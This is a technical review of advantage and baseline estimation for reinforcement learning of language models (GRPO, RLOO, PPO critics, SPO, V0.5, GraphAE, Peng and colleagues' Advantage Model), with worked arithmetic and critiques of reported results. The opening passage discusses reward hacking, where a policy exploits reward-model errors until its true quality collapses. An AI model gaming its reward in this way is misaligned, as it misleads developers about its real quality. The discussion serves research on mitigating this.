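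The large gain for Pythia 1B is convincing, and it held for groups of 4, 8 and 16 answers. The differences for Qwen2.5 3B on TL;DR are within the variation between runs, several of the earlier methods were run only once at the larger sizes, and on Qwen2.5 1.5B an earlier method was clearly better. For every method, the gold model that scored the results was also used to choose the settings, and a developer without a gold model could not do the same. The gains were largest when the reward model had little training data. At a KL penalty of β = 0.001, the policy's true quality collapsed with either method, so the reweighting doesn't replace the penalty.

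These experiments also don't establish that flipped signs are the main cause of reward hacking. The reweighting changes both the size and the direction of updates, and either change could keep the policy close to answers that the reward model judges accurately. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the size of a score matter too, because a single one can shift the group mean. Suppose three answers deserve scores of 2, 1 and 0, which give advantages of +1, 0 and −1. If the reward model mistakenly gives the worst answer a 6, the mean rises from 1 to 3, and the advantages become −1, −2 and +3. The best answer now has a negative advantage even though its score was correct.

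## How the expected reward is estimated

The expected reward V(x) depends on every answer the policy could write, so developers have to estimate it. They can sample some answers and average their scores, or train a network to predict the average. Either way, an error in the estimate adds gradient variance roughly in proportion to the square of the error.

Most of the experiments used tasks that a program can check. The program compares a maths answer with the known solution, or runs the submitted code, and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. V(x) is then p, the policy's pass rate on that prompt. A pass/fail reward has a meaningful zero, while the scores of a reward model trained on A/B comparisons have an arbitrary offset for each prompt. An estimator that does well on pass/fail tasks may therefore perform differently on reward-model scores, for which there is much less evidence.

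### The mean of a group of answers

The simplest estimators use only the scores of K answers that the policy generates for the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the mean of all K scores from each score, while REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the mean of the other K − 1 scores.

Suppose one of four answers passes. The group mean is 0.25, so before dividing by the standard deviation, GRPO gives the passing answer an advantage of +0.75 and each failing answer −0.25. RLOO gives the passing answer a baseline of 0 and an advantage of +1, and each failing answer a baseline of 1/3 and an advantage of −1/3. These GRPO advantages are three quarters of RLOO's, or (K − 1)/K in general for K answers.

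How accurate is such a small average? For pass/fail rewards, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *LE CRITIQUE*, give the variance of the leave-one-out mean as

p(1 − p)/(K − 1).

A pass/fail reward with pass probability p has variance p(1 − p), and averaging K − 1 independent rewards divides that variance by K − 1. At p = 0.5 and K = 8, the average has variance 0.25/7 ≈ 0.036 and a standard deviation of about 0.19. Doubling K to 16 only reduces the standard deviation to about 0.13, and it halves the number of prompts in a batch of fixed size.

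The formula requires only that the answers be independent, so it also holds for reward-model scores if p(1 − p) is replaced by the variance of the scores on that prompt. If a policy's answers to a coding prompt are equally likely to score 5 or 6, the variance is again 0.25, and eight answers again give a typical error of 0.19. Even with K = 2, the one extra answer completely cancels the offset shared by all the scores. The baseline is then 5 or 6, which is off by 0.5, whereas the zero baseline of raw scores is off by 5.5.

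Group means need no extra network, but they require several answers to every prompt, and the update has to wait for the slowest answer. When all K rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. With pass/fail rewards, this happens with probability pᴷ + (1 − p)ᴷ, where p is the probability that an answer passes, or 43% at p = 0.9 and K = 8. Xu and Ding (2025) found in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* that the share of answers in such groups rose from roughly 60% to over 80% during GRPO training on maths problems.

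DAPO, a variant of GRPO, avoids groups of answers that all pass or all fail by sampling until each prompt has at least one of each. If each answer passes with probability p, this takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 answers on average, which is 3 at p = 0.5, about 10 at p = 0.9 and about 100 at p = 0.99.

Uniform groups, in which every answer gets the same score, waste computation but don't bias the leave-one-out (RLOO) estimate. If the probability of passing is 0.9, an exact baseline would give each passing answer +0.1 and each failing answer −0.9. With groups of eight, RLOO gives every answer zero when all eight pass, but when seven pass and one fails, it gives each passing answer +0.14 and the failing answer −1. Over many groups, the average update matches the one from the exact baseline. Uniform groups are mainly a problem in pass/fail tasks, because reward models output real numbers and rarely give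 two different answers exactly the same score.

### A running record for each prompt

Instead of sampling a fresh group, a developer can remember how the policy did on the same prompt before. Single-stream Policy Optimization (SPO), the method of Xu and Ding, stores two numbers per prompt, a weighted count of passes α and of fails β, and uses α/(α + β) as the baseline. After each new answer it multiplies both counts by a factor ρ and then adds 1 to one of them. The factor is

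ρ = 2^(−D/D_half), kept between a minimum and a maximum,

where D is the KL divergence between the current policy and the one that last answered the prompt, and D_half is a setting. The more the policy has changed, the faster old results fade.

A prompt with α = 6 and β = 2 has a baseline of 0.75. If the next answer fails, its advantage is −0.75. SPO uses the baseline from before the update so that the baseline is independent of the new answer. If the policy has barely changed and ρ is 0.9, the counts become 5.4 and 2.8, and the new estimate is 0.66. With ρ = 0.5, they become 3 and 2, and the estimate is 0.60. For rewards other than pass/fail, Xu and Ding propose an ordinary moving average of the scores.

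SPO needs one answer per prompt at each step, plus eight per prompt at the start to initialise its record. Choi and colleagues argue that collecting these starting estimates for every prompt and every new model takes a prohibitive amount of computation when the training set is large. Xu and Ding spread that computation across experiments by reusing their estimates.

"Single-stream Policy Optimization" trained Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, to solve maths problems with a Python interpreter, and tested it on five sets of competition problems with 32 answers per problem. The majority answer was correct 63.8% of the time with SPO and 60.4% with GRPO. The average accuracy of individual answers was nearly equal, at 56.0% and 55.7%, and on one set, AIME 2024, GRPO led by 77.6% to 74.9%. Training maximises the average, so the evidence for a better policy is weaker than the majority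 votes suggest. SPO also normalises advantages over the whole batch and samples prompts with pass rates near one half more often, so the gain may not come from the baseline alone. Using the record of each prompt's past results as the baseline cut the variance of the learning signal by nearly half compared with raw rewards.

Xu and Ding also report a 4.35-fold speed-up, but it comes from a simulation. Collecting the first 24 of 48 independent answers took 112 seconds, while collecting the first three of six groups of eight answers took 486 seconds.

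Keeping an average of past rewards for each prompt does not help with prompts the policy has never answered, and the average becomes outdated if the policy seldom returns to a prompt. In RLHF, retraining the reward model midway, as Ziegler and colleagues did 19 times, can also shift the prompt offsets, which would make all the stored averages wrong at once.

### The PPO critic

PPO's critic takes the prompt and the part of the answer written so far, and predicts the final reward. It is usually about as large as the policy and starts as a copy of the policy or the reward model, with a new final layer that outputs one number. In the simplest version, training minimises the squared difference between the prediction at each token and the answer's final reward. The prediction before the first token is an estimate of V(x).

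The critic's predictions later in an answer draw on more of its text. For example, if a policy solves a puzzle half the time, the critic might predict 0.5 at the start of an answer and 0.1 after a bad move midway through. If the answer fails, every token up to and including the bad move gets an advantage of −0.5, and later tokens get −0.1. Using a group mean instead would give every token in the answer the same advantage.

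PPO often uses generalized advantage estimation, which adds up later changes in the prediction, weighting a change l tokens ahead by λˡ. At λ = 1, the sum is the final reward minus the current prediction. A smaller λ reduces noise but makes training depend more on the critic's predictions, whose errors can bias the update. Choosing λ needs care for long answers because at λ = 0.95, a reward 200 tokens away keeps only 0.0035% of its weight.

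Venkatraman and colleagues tried λ = 0.999888, which keeps 40% of the weight over 8,192 tokens, and got clearly higher rewards than with λ = 1 on a set of reasoning puzzles. They point out that earlier studies that judged critics inadequate had mostly compared λ = 1 with much smaller values. DeepSeek's developers reported only 0.95 and 1 for their R1 model. The result from Venkatraman and colleagues rests on two runs per setting, but it is a good reason to doubt some of the earlier negative findings about critics.

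Estimating the expected reward with a critic requires a second large network. Choi and colleagues estimate that this roughly doubles memory use and the computation needed for optimisation. In Venkatraman and colleagues' runs, the critic added two machines with eight GPUs each to a set-up that otherwise used two to four machines.

A critic can also fail on prompts it wasn't trained on. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *V0*, trained a value network with the same architecture as the policy to predict from the prompt whether the policy would solve the problem. They measured AUC, the probability that a problem the policy usually solves gets a higher prediction than one it usually fails. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The network scored 0.83 to 0.90 over training runs in which problems recurred, but only 0.51 to 0.56 on new problems, so it had apparently memorised the difficulty of individual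 problems. The test was hard for the network, because it trained for five passes at every step on at most a few hundred problems and, unlike PPO's critic, had no partial answer to base its predictions on.

### Critics against group means

Venkatraman and colleagues compared the two directly on pass/fail tasks, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and several answers per prompt in every condition. They set λ = 1 and trained the critic for just 20 updates before starting to train the policy. The table shows each alternative relative to the plain group mean.

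| Task | Answers per prompt | Critic | Mixture of critic and group mean | Critic with extra information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym, short puzzles | 8 | better | better | better |
| CodeIO, predicting a program's input or output | 4 | slightly worse | level | better |
| Sudoku, one cell per turn | 4 | worse | worse, by less | better |

The critic did better than the alternative on the short puzzles but worse on Sudoku, where it had to predict whether a half-filled grid could still be completed, which is nearly as hard as solving the puzzle.

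The last column shows results when the critic is given information that the policy can't use. This was the correct answer on the puzzles, the solved grid on Sudoku, and the other three answers in the group with their rewards on CodeIO. None of this information depends on the tokens being scored, so the average update stays the same. The gain over the ordinary critic was largest on Sudoku, and the critic with extra information explained more of the variation in rewards on every task. So the quality of its predictions had limited the ordinary critic on Sudoku. The method requires suitable extra information. Open-ended questions have no equivalent of a solved grid, but other answers to the same prompt are always available.

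The mixture, called TETHER, needs no such information. Its baseline is

(1 − ρ) × leave-one-out mean + ρ × critic's prediction.

Training begins with ρ = 0, which makes the method the same as RLOO. (This ρ is unrelated to the one in SPO.) After each batch, the method finds the ρ that would have best predicted that batch's rewards, adds it to a running average and uses that average for the next batch. TETHER also beat the group mean in a fourth task, proving theorems in the formal language Lean.

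The critic alone did worst on Sudoku, yet ρ settled higher there than on any other task, so the critic was evidently useful by late training. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that the critic's early errors had already slowed the policy's learning, and that the slower policy then gave the critic worse data. The mixture's smaller loss fits this hypothesis.

The critic runs used more hardware than the group-mean runs, and each result is an average of two or three runs. The experiments show that a critic can beat a group mean on pass/fail tasks if it predicts well. They don't show whether the same is true for reward-model scores, where a critic would also have to learn each prompt's offset.

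### Reading the value from the policy itself

POISE, a method by Choi and colleagues, predicts the expected reward from the policy's own activations. It uses a linear regression with three inputs: the average activation over the last tokens of the prompt, the average activation over the last tokens of the reasoning, and the policy's average uncertainty about each next token. The regression learns to predict the reward of one answer from the inputs recorded for a second answer to the same prompt. The policy computes the activations anyway, so POISE adds negligible computation.

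Two models were trained on 92,000 problems from six fields, including maths, code and logic, with the same computing budget for every method. The table gives average scores over 17 benchmarks.

| Method | Answers per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 2 | 56.42 | 48.32 |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.75 | 47.96 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.10 | 49.92 |

POISE and RLOO used the same number of answers per prompt, so POISE's lead of about 1.6 points comes from replacing the other answer's reward with a prediction. RLOO nearly tied with DAPO, although RLOO's baseline is a single pass or fail. The larger number of prompts in each batch seems to have made up for that.

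In a separate test on maths problems, POISE averaged 50.1% and PPO with a full-sized critic averaged 49.3%. When Choi and colleagues let each answer's activations set its own baseline, the score fell to 40.7%, which shows how much damage an answer-dependent baseline can do. All of these rewards were pass/fail. They leave open whether activations can also predict the noisier, graded scores from a judge or rubric.

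### Predicting reward-model scores from the prompt

Hasanaliyev and colleagues tested prediction on reward-model scores. They took 4,000 prompts, 1,000 each from coding, maths, instruction following and general chat. Five language models from the Llama and Gemma families each wrote 32 answers to every prompt, 640,000 in total, and three reward models scored them. The prediction target was the mean of each set of 32 scores.

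The predictor used only the prompt, not the answer. A small off-the-shelf network turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning. Ridge regression then fitted a weighted sum of these numbers to the target, minimising the squared error plus a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. Half the prompts were used for fitting and half for testing.

The reported R² is the share of the variation between prompts that the prediction accounts for. Perfect predictions give 1, and predicting the same average for every prompt gives 0. A negative value means the predictions are less accurate than that average. The ranges cover the five language models.

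| Reward model | All prompts | Coding | Maths | Instruction following | General chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant-RM | 0.46 to 0.59 | 0.26 to 0.50 | 0.19 to 0.34 | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0.39 to 0.49 |
| GRM-2B-RM | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.51 to 0.61 | −0.21 to 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.19 | 0.24 to 0.30 |
| InternLM-RM | 0.22 to 0.44 | 0.17 to 0.36 | 0.02 to 0.12 | −0.14 to 0.06 | 0.15 to 0.25 |

With OpenAssistant-RM, a simple linear formula accounts for about half of the variation. Part of that comes from differences between the four categories, since R² within each category is mostly lower, and in maths it is only 0.19 to 0.34. With the other two reward models, the maths predictions are close to useless.

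It is surprising that the prediction works at all, because A/B comparisons only constrain the differences between scores for the same prompt. If a different random number were added to all the scores of each prompt, the scores would fit the comparisons equally well, but the expected reward would be unpredictable. Hasanaliyev and colleagues add that the language models might have reacted erratically to small details of a prompt, which would also have kept a linear formula from working.

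They tentatively suggested two explanations for the result. A single scale may help the network generalise, and some answers, such as refusals, may score low on every prompt. The training data may favour a single scale because they contain many prompts with only a few answers each. The result doesn't seem to be due to a large number of refusals among the sampled answers.

A reward model can add an arbitrary but predictable offset to its scores for a certain kind of prompt. This is fine for a baseline, which has to match the scores the reward model actually gives, but it means that a high predicted reward doesn't prove the policy is good at that kind of prompt.

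The offset doesn't affect the paper's main application, which sends each prompt to the language model with the highest predicted reward. The same reward model scores all the language models, so the offset cancels out in the comparison. This routing worked about as well as predicting the winner directly from pairs of answers, and better than sending every prompt to the same model.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues didn't train a policy with this predictor as a baseline, but its R² allows a rough comparison with sampling another answer. In the example with two coding and two factual answers, the variance between prompts is 6.25. An R² of 0.54 would leave a squared error of 2.9, while one extra sampled answer leaves 0.25. When scores differ far more between prompts than within them, one more answer estimates the expected reward better than a prediction of this quality. The regression also describes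 a fixed language model, so a developer would have to refit it as the policy learns.

### A predictor for any policy

The regression has to be refitted because it takes only the prompt as input, and the expected reward also depends on the policy. V0, by Zhang and colleagues, also takes a description of the policy, which is a list of 256 earlier prompts, each marked as a pass or a fail. When the policy improves, the developer gives V0 recent results instead of refitting it.

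A frozen network turns each prompt into an embedding, and a small adapter condenses it into a short row of features. TabPFN, a network that other researchers pretrained to predict from small tables, uses the 256 rows and their results to estimate a pass probability for the new prompt. Only the adapter is trained for this task, on hundreds of snapshots of three language models at different stages of learning.

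One part of its loss is a Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of prompts for the same policy, which pushes the prediction for a solved problem above the prediction for a failed one. Adding a constant to all of a policy's predictions leaves this loss unchanged, just as adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt leaves a reward model's loss unchanged, so a ranking alone can't supply a baseline. Zhang and colleagues add a second loss that compares the predicted probability with the actual pass rate, which sets the zero point. RLHF has no equivalent of the pass rate when its only data are A/B comparisons, but the scores of the finished reward model can serve as the target.

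On unseen problems, V0 reached an AUC of 0.69 to 0.71, compared with 0.51 to 0.56 for the conventional value network. Its squared error was about 0.14 to 0.17, compared with 0.27 to 0.58. V0's estimates were clearly better but still crude. At p = 0.5, averaging two sampled answers gives a squared error of 0.125, slightly lower than V0's.

### Combining a prediction with a few samples

V0.5, the successor by Zhang and colleagues, treats this prediction as a starting point and corrects it with a few answers. It uses rewards of +1 and −1. With k sampled answers, the baseline is

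w × (mean of the k rewards) + (1 − w) × prediction.

The mean is right on average but noisy, with variance σ². The prediction has no sampling noise but is wrong by some amount Δ. The expected squared error of the combination is w²σ² + (1 − w)²Δ², and it is smallest at

w = Δ²/(Δ² + σ²).

Neither σ² nor Δ² is known, so V0.5 estimates both. The variance of one ±1 reward is at most 1, so the variance of the mean of k rewards is at most 1/k, and V0.5 uses this bound as σ². To estimate Δ², it takes the squared gap between the mean and the prediction and subtracts 1/k, because noise in the mean would produce a gap even if the prediction were correct. If the result is negative, V0.5 uses 0 instead.

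Suppose the prediction is 0.2, a pass rate of 60%, and k = 4. If three of the four answers pass, the mean is 0.5. The squared gap is 0.09, less than the 0.25 that noise could explain, so w is 0 and the baseline stays at 0.2. If all four fail, the mean is −1 and the squared gap is 1.44. Subtracting 0.25 gives Δ² = 1.19, so w is 1.19/1.44 = 0.83 and the baseline drops to −0.79, most of the way to the sample mean. The baseline moves away from the prediction only when the squared gap is larger than noise could explain.

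V0.5 also samples more answers when the two disagree. It adds two at a time, recalculating as it goes, and aims for a total of 16 − 1/Δ². It stops at four answers in the first case and aims for about 15 in the second.

The mean includes the answer being scored, and w also depends on it, so the baseline depends on that answer and the average update is not exactly the policy gradient. With a fixed number of answers, computing the mean and w from only the other answers would remove the problem.

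Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems and tested it on six maths benchmarks. They report faster learning than with GRPO or DAPO and a final improvement of over 10% on some benchmarks. Even without the extra sampling, groups of four and eight outperformed GRPO with groups of sixteen. Groups of one and two failed to converge because, with so few ±1 rewards, the mean changed in large steps and the rule repeatedly rejected good predictions.

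These results probably overstate the benefit of the prediction somewhat. Zhang and colleagues held the number of answers per step constant, so smaller groups meant more prompts per batch, which lowers gradient variance by itself. The predictor had also been trained on data from earlier training runs of the same Qwen model. Training it took about 40 hours on 128 GPUs, while the reinforcement learning ran on 32, so it is worth training only if a developer reuses it many times. The rule for σ² assumes rewards between −1 and 1, so using it with reward-model scores would require a different bound and a predictor that accounts for the offsets.

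### Using more of the reward model than its score

Li, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, trained policies on scores from a preference reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Their method, GraphAE, also uses the reward model's last hidden state, the list of numbers from which its final layer computes the score. Their theory is that similar answers should get similar scores, and that much of the difference between those scores is noise.

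For each pair of answers in a group, GraphAE computes a similarity between 0 and 1 from the distance between their hidden states. It then looks for new scores that stay close to the old ones but differ little between similar answers, by solving

(I + λL) × new scores = old scores.

Here I is the identity matrix, L is a matrix built from the similarities, and λ sets the amount of smoothing (it is unrelated to PPO's λ). GRPO or RLOO then calculates advantages from the new scores as usual.

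Suppose three answers score 6, 4 and 3. The first two have almost identical hidden states, and the third resembles neither. With λ = 1, the first two scores become 5.33 and 4.67, and the third stays at 3. The advantages change from +1.67, −0.33 and −1.33 to +1.00, +0.33 and −1.33. The second answer now has a positive advantage because it resembles the best one.

The mean is 4.33 before and after. The equation always preserves the group's total, so GraphAE does not change the estimate of expected reward. It does change the individual scores, so unlike a baseline, it can change the average update and the target policy of training. A prompt offset still cancels, because adding a constant to the old scores adds the same constant to the new ones.

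The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares the policy's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The figures are the percentage of comparisons the policy won, adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that limits updates per answer instead of per token.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B with GraphAE | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with GraphAE |
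|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 33.74 | – | 22.09 | – |
| PPO with a critic | 35.60 | – | 34.60 | – |
| GRPO | 36.26 | 42.85 | 34.85 | 37.56 |
| GSPO | 35.76 | 40.63 | 36.47 | 37.85 |
| RLOO | 35.90 | 39.50 | 34.23 | 36.13 |

The controls are convincing evidence that the reward model's hidden states contain useful information that the score leaves out. Pulling all the scores towards the group mean by the same proportion had little effect. Measuring similarity by the scores alone performed about as well as plain GRPO, and using the policy's hidden states gave only part of the gain. When Li and colleagues shuffled the hidden states among the answers, the results fell below GRPO's. Language models judged all the benchmarks, though, so people may not prefer the answers as strongly.

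The same table compares critics with group means on reward-model scores, which the pass/fail studies can't do. PPO, GRPO and RLOO finish within 0.7 points of one another on both models. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark judged by a language model, PPO scored 52.9% with Qwen and RLOO scored 50.8%, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. Neither approach is clearly better here, whereas the critic did better on the short puzzles and worse on Sudoku.

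## The Advantage Model: a scorer trained to output the advantage

The Advantage Model is a scorer trained to output the advantage directly, that is, the reward minus its expected value. Most of these methods instead leave the reward model unchanged and estimate the expected reward separately. Peng and colleagues introduced the Advantage Model in September 2023 in a technical report from Tencent AI Lab, which they labelled "work in progress" and have not revised since.

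Peng and colleagues wanted to remove the mismatch between their reward model's scores for code generation and for question answering. They argue that such differences can lead to reward hacking, and that normalising rewards during training isn't enough because the means and variances keep shifting.

### From a definition to a formula

The output of the Advantage Model, a(x, y), starts from this definition:

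a(x, y) = r(x, y) − average over answers y′ drawn from π′ of [π(y′|x)/π′(y′|x)] r(x, y′)

Here π is the current policy and π′ is the model that wrote the answers in the comparison data. The ratio of the probabilities that π and π′ give an answer is an importance weight, which corrects for the difference between the two models. Suppose the two coding answers score 6 and 5. If π′ gave each answer half the time and π gives the better one 90% of the time, the weights are 1.8 and 0.2. The weighted average is (1.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 5)/2 = 5.9, which is the expected reward of the current policy.

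Importance weights become unreliable for long answers because the weight for a whole answer is the product of the probability ratios for its tokens. If the current policy makes every token of a 200-token answer 5% more probable than the older model did, the weight is about 17,000. A few weights of this size can dominate the average. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) later applied importance weights to the training of an ordinary reward model and proved bounds on the estimation error.

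Peng and colleagues add a learned function e(x) to represent the expected reward of the current policy. Their final formula is

a(x, y) = r(x, y) − [(N − K)/N] e(x) − (1/N) × sum over k of [π(y|x)/πₖ(y|x)] r(x, y),

where K is the number of other models that supplied comparison answers, πₖ is the kth of them, and N controls how much weight the current policy gets relative to the others. They give no values for N or K.

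The last term contains the score of y itself, whereas the definition has an average over answers y′. The amount subtracted therefore depends on the answer, so it isn't a pure baseline. If the current policy and the older models all give y the same probability, every weight is 1 and the formula becomes [(N − K)/N] × [r(x, y) − e(x)], a scaled-down advantage. With other weights, the formula can rank a worse answer above a better one. In the coding example, with N = 4, K = 1 and e(x) = 5.9, the better answer gets 6 − 4.425 − 2.7 = −1.125 and the worse one gets 5 − 4.425 − 0.25 = +0.325. The exact advantages are +0.1 and −0.9. A prompt offset also no longer cancels. Adding 10 to both scores and to e(x) would lower the first result by 2 and raise the second by 2.

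Training can partly compensate for this. The losses apply to a rather than r, so the network can learn values of r that produce a sensible a, but the weights change whenever the policy does. The formula may also contain a notation error. If Peng and colleagues meant the sum to run over other sampled answers, the last term would be an ordinary baseline.

The importance weights may not have played any part in the experiments. All the answers in the Chinese dataset came from one supervised model. The English dataset, HH-RLHF, contains answers from Anthropic's models, whose parameters are not public, so Peng and colleagues had no direct way to compute the probabilities in the formula. With K = 0, the weights disappear and the formula becomes r(x, y) − e(x).

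### The ranking loss and the bounding losses

For a comparison in which a person preferred one answer, with output a_w, to another, with output a_l, the loss is

−log σ(a_w − a_l) − log σ(m − a_w) − log σ(m + a_l).

The first term is the ranking loss, the same Bradley–Terry loss that trains an ordinary reward model. The other two are bounding losses, which grow when the preferred answer scores well above the margin m or the rejected answer scores well below −m. Peng and colleagues set m to 2.5 for every prompt. They suspected that the right margin might depend on how hard it is to learn the reward for similar prompts, but left this for future work.

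They did not work out which scores minimise the loss. The analysis that follows is not theirs, though it needs nothing beyond the formula.

If one player beats another in every game, the Bradley–Terry estimate of the gap between their ratings is infinite. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) keeps such estimates finite by adding invented observations to the real ones. One can read the bounding losses in the same way, as adding two invented comparisons to every human choice. The term −log σ(m − a_w) is the Bradley–Terry loss for the preferred answer losing to a phantom answer with a fixed score of 2.5, and −log σ(m + a_l) is the loss for the rejected answer beating a phantom with a score of −2.5.

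Suppose a prompt has one pair of answers and people always prefer the same one. The plain loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores widens, but adding the bounding losses makes the total loss smallest at a finite gap. The total loss is convex and stays the same when the two scores are swapped and their signs reversed, so its minimum has the form a_w = a and a_l = −a. Setting the slope to zero gives σ(2a) = σ(m − a), so a = m/3. With m = 2.5, the two answers score +0.83 and −0.83, a gap of 1.67, which implies an 84% preference for the winning answer. The upper phantom, the two answers and the lower phantom are then evenly spaced.

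The bounding losses also narrow the gap when people disagree, as these solutions of the same equations show.

| Share of people who prefer the better answer | Gap under the plain loss | Gap with bounding losses | Preference implied by the narrower gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.0 | 0.70 | 67% |
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.28 | 78% |
| 100% | no limit | 1.67 | 84% |

A scorer that minimised this loss perfectly would therefore be underconfident, by an amount that depends on the margin m. With m = 5, the implied preference would rise to 97% for a pair where people always choose the same answer.

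The bounding losses also determine the prompt offset, which A/B comparisons do not. For any given gap between the two scores, these losses are smallest when the scores average zero. If a scorer gave the two coding answers 6 and 5, the ranking loss would be 0.31 and the bounding losses would add 3.53. Moving the scores to +0.5 and −0.5 would leave the ranking loss unchanged and reduce the bounding losses to 0.25.

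The same two phantoms are compared with the answers to every prompt, so they connect prompts that no human comparison connects, just as two imaginary players who visited both of the separate chess clubs would link their ratings. But the results of the phantom comparisons are invented and are the same for every pair, so two excellent answers to one prompt and two terrible answers to another would both end up centred on zero.

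This zero point is the middle of the answers in the comparison data, which can differ from the current policy's expected reward. For example, if the policy gives the better coding answer 90% of the time, the exact advantages are +0.1 and −0.9. Their midpoint is −0.4, but the bounding losses push the midpoint of the model's scores towards zero.

Peng and colleagues define e(x) as the expected reward, but describe no separate loss that would fit it to the scores of sampled answers. If e(x) is trained only on the loss above and K = 0, the ranking loss does not affect it, because e(x) cancels out of the gap. The bounding losses would then push e(x) towards whatever value centres the pairs. The network that outputs r could learn the same offset without e(x), so the Advantage Model would amount to an ordinary reward model with two extra losses.

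Alternatively, e(x) might match the policy's true average score. Any offset in r would then cancel before it reached the bounding losses, so those losses could only narrow the gaps. The best gap would depend on the policy as well as on people's choices. For the pair where people always prefer the same answer, the best gap would be 1.67 if the policy gave each answer half the time, and 1.36 if it gave the better answer 90% of the time.

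### Accuracy and calibration of the scorer

Peng and colleagues trained both scorers from the 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOMZ, an open multilingual language model. The English dataset, HH-RLHF, had 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons for training, and another 8,500 for testing. For the proprietary Chinese dataset, annotators wrote prompts for a range of tasks, the supervised model wrote five answers to each prompt, and five annotators ranked the answers. Training lasted one pass through the data because the scorers overfitted after that.

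They measured within-prompt accuracy, or how often the scorer ranks the human-preferred answer higher, and expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better. To compute ECE, they grouped comparisons by the probability, implied by the score gap, that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. They then averaged the difference between that probability and how often the answer was preferred.

| Data | Scorer | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
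|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Reward model | 69.25 | 4.70 |
| HH-RLHF | Advantage Model | 69.43 | 3.48 |
| Proprietary | Reward model | 74.75 | 5.35 |
| Proprietary | Advantage Model | 75.28 | 3.83 |

The accuracy gain on HH-RLHF is 0.18 percentage points, about 15 comparisons out of 8,500, which is well within sampling error. Peng and colleagues make only a modest claim about this gain. They aimed to maintain accuracy while improving calibration, and ECE fell by more than a quarter on both datasets.

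Peng and colleagues attribute the better calibration to modelling advantages directly. That explanation can't be right if the expected reward depends only on the prompt, because subtracting it doesn't change any implied preference. The bounding losses are a more likely cause. The ordinary reward model was overconfident in most cases, meaning that the gaps between its scores were too wide, and the bounding losses narrow them. Dividing the reward model's scores by one well-chosen constant would also narrow the gaps, and would take almost no extra work. Without a comparison against a reward model rescaled this way, it is hard to say what the Advantage Model adds.

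The ordinary reward model's mean scores differed markedly from task to task, while the Advantage Model's means and standard deviations varied less. One would expect this from losses that pull every pair towards zero, and it doesn't show that the tasks should have had equal means.

Other developers have tried centring alone. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) combined several reward models. Their scores can't be combined meaningfully if each model has its own offset for every prompt, because the lowest score may only reflect the lowest offset. The paper therefore added a penalty proportional to the square of the two scores' sum, (r(x, y_w) + r(x, y_l))². On a prompt with a single pair, this centres the scores on zero without constraining the difference between them.

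A similar penalty is now a standard option. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends applying it with a setting in TRL, an open-source library for training language models. It describes the penalty as subtracting the mean score of the current policy's answers. But the penalty applies during reward-model training, so it centres scores on the comparison data, and the policy's mean score can later drift from zero. The Advantage Model has the same problem if e(x) is trained only on comparisons.

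*BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the penalty on a reward model for images and text, with weights from 0 to 0.1, and left it out of the default recipe. The benchmarks measured how often the model ranked two answers correctly. A prompt offset shifts both answers' scores equally and can't change their ranking, so the tests could show harm from the penalty but not the intended benefit of centring.

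*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) gives better evidence that unbounded scores are a real problem. It trained reward models on graded judgements, such as "slightly better" or "much better". The scores of preferred and rejected answers diverged to extreme values without a regularising penalty and stayed bounded with one. This penalty acts on the thresholds between grades, so the result supports limiting the scale in general rather than the particular losses of the Advantage Model.

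### Training a policy on the scores

The policy was the 176-billion-parameter version of BLOOMZ, about 25 times the size of the scorer. Peng and colleagues first fine-tuned it on supervised examples, then ran PPO for 100 steps with a batch size of 256. The prompts came from two public instruction datasets, COIG and Firefly, with 64,364 for training and 2,623 for testing. They used a separate retention set of 1,704 examples from the supervised test data to check for catastrophic forgetting, which here means PPO damaging skills that the supervised model already had.

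GPT-4 compared each trained policy's answers with those of the supervised model. The figures are percentages.

| Scorer used in PPO | Main set: wins | Losses | Ties | Retention set: wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 12.72 | 12.62 | 74.66 | 16.87 | 29.28 | 53.84 |
| Advantage Model | 14.87 | 10.38 | 74.74 | 9.70 | 8.44 | 81.86 |

On the main set, the policy trained with the ordinary reward model did no better than the supervised model, while the one trained with the Advantage Model won 4.5 percentage points more often than it lost. This is a modest lead, and three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Peng and colleagues don't give the number of comparisons, and 12.72% doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 2,623 test prompts. The difference between the two policies' margins would be roughly three standard errors with about 2,623 comparisons, or two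 with 1,000.

The difference on the retention set is much larger. Wins minus losses came to −12.4 points with the ordinary reward model and +1.3 points with the Advantage Model. The Advantage Model policy won less often, but it did better overall because it lost far less often. Ties made up 82% of its comparisons, against 54% for the other policy. On these prompts, its answers seem to have stayed closer in quality to those of the supervised model.

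A stronger KL penalty would have much the same effect, and narrowing the score gaps without changing β amounts to strengthening the penalty. For a pair that people decide 73 to 27, the bounding losses reduce the gap from 1 to 0.70, equivalent to raising β by about 40%. Peng and colleagues report no KL divergences for the two policies, so readers can't tell how far each one moved from its starting point. On the main set, the two policies tied with the supervised model equally often, which gives this explanation less support.

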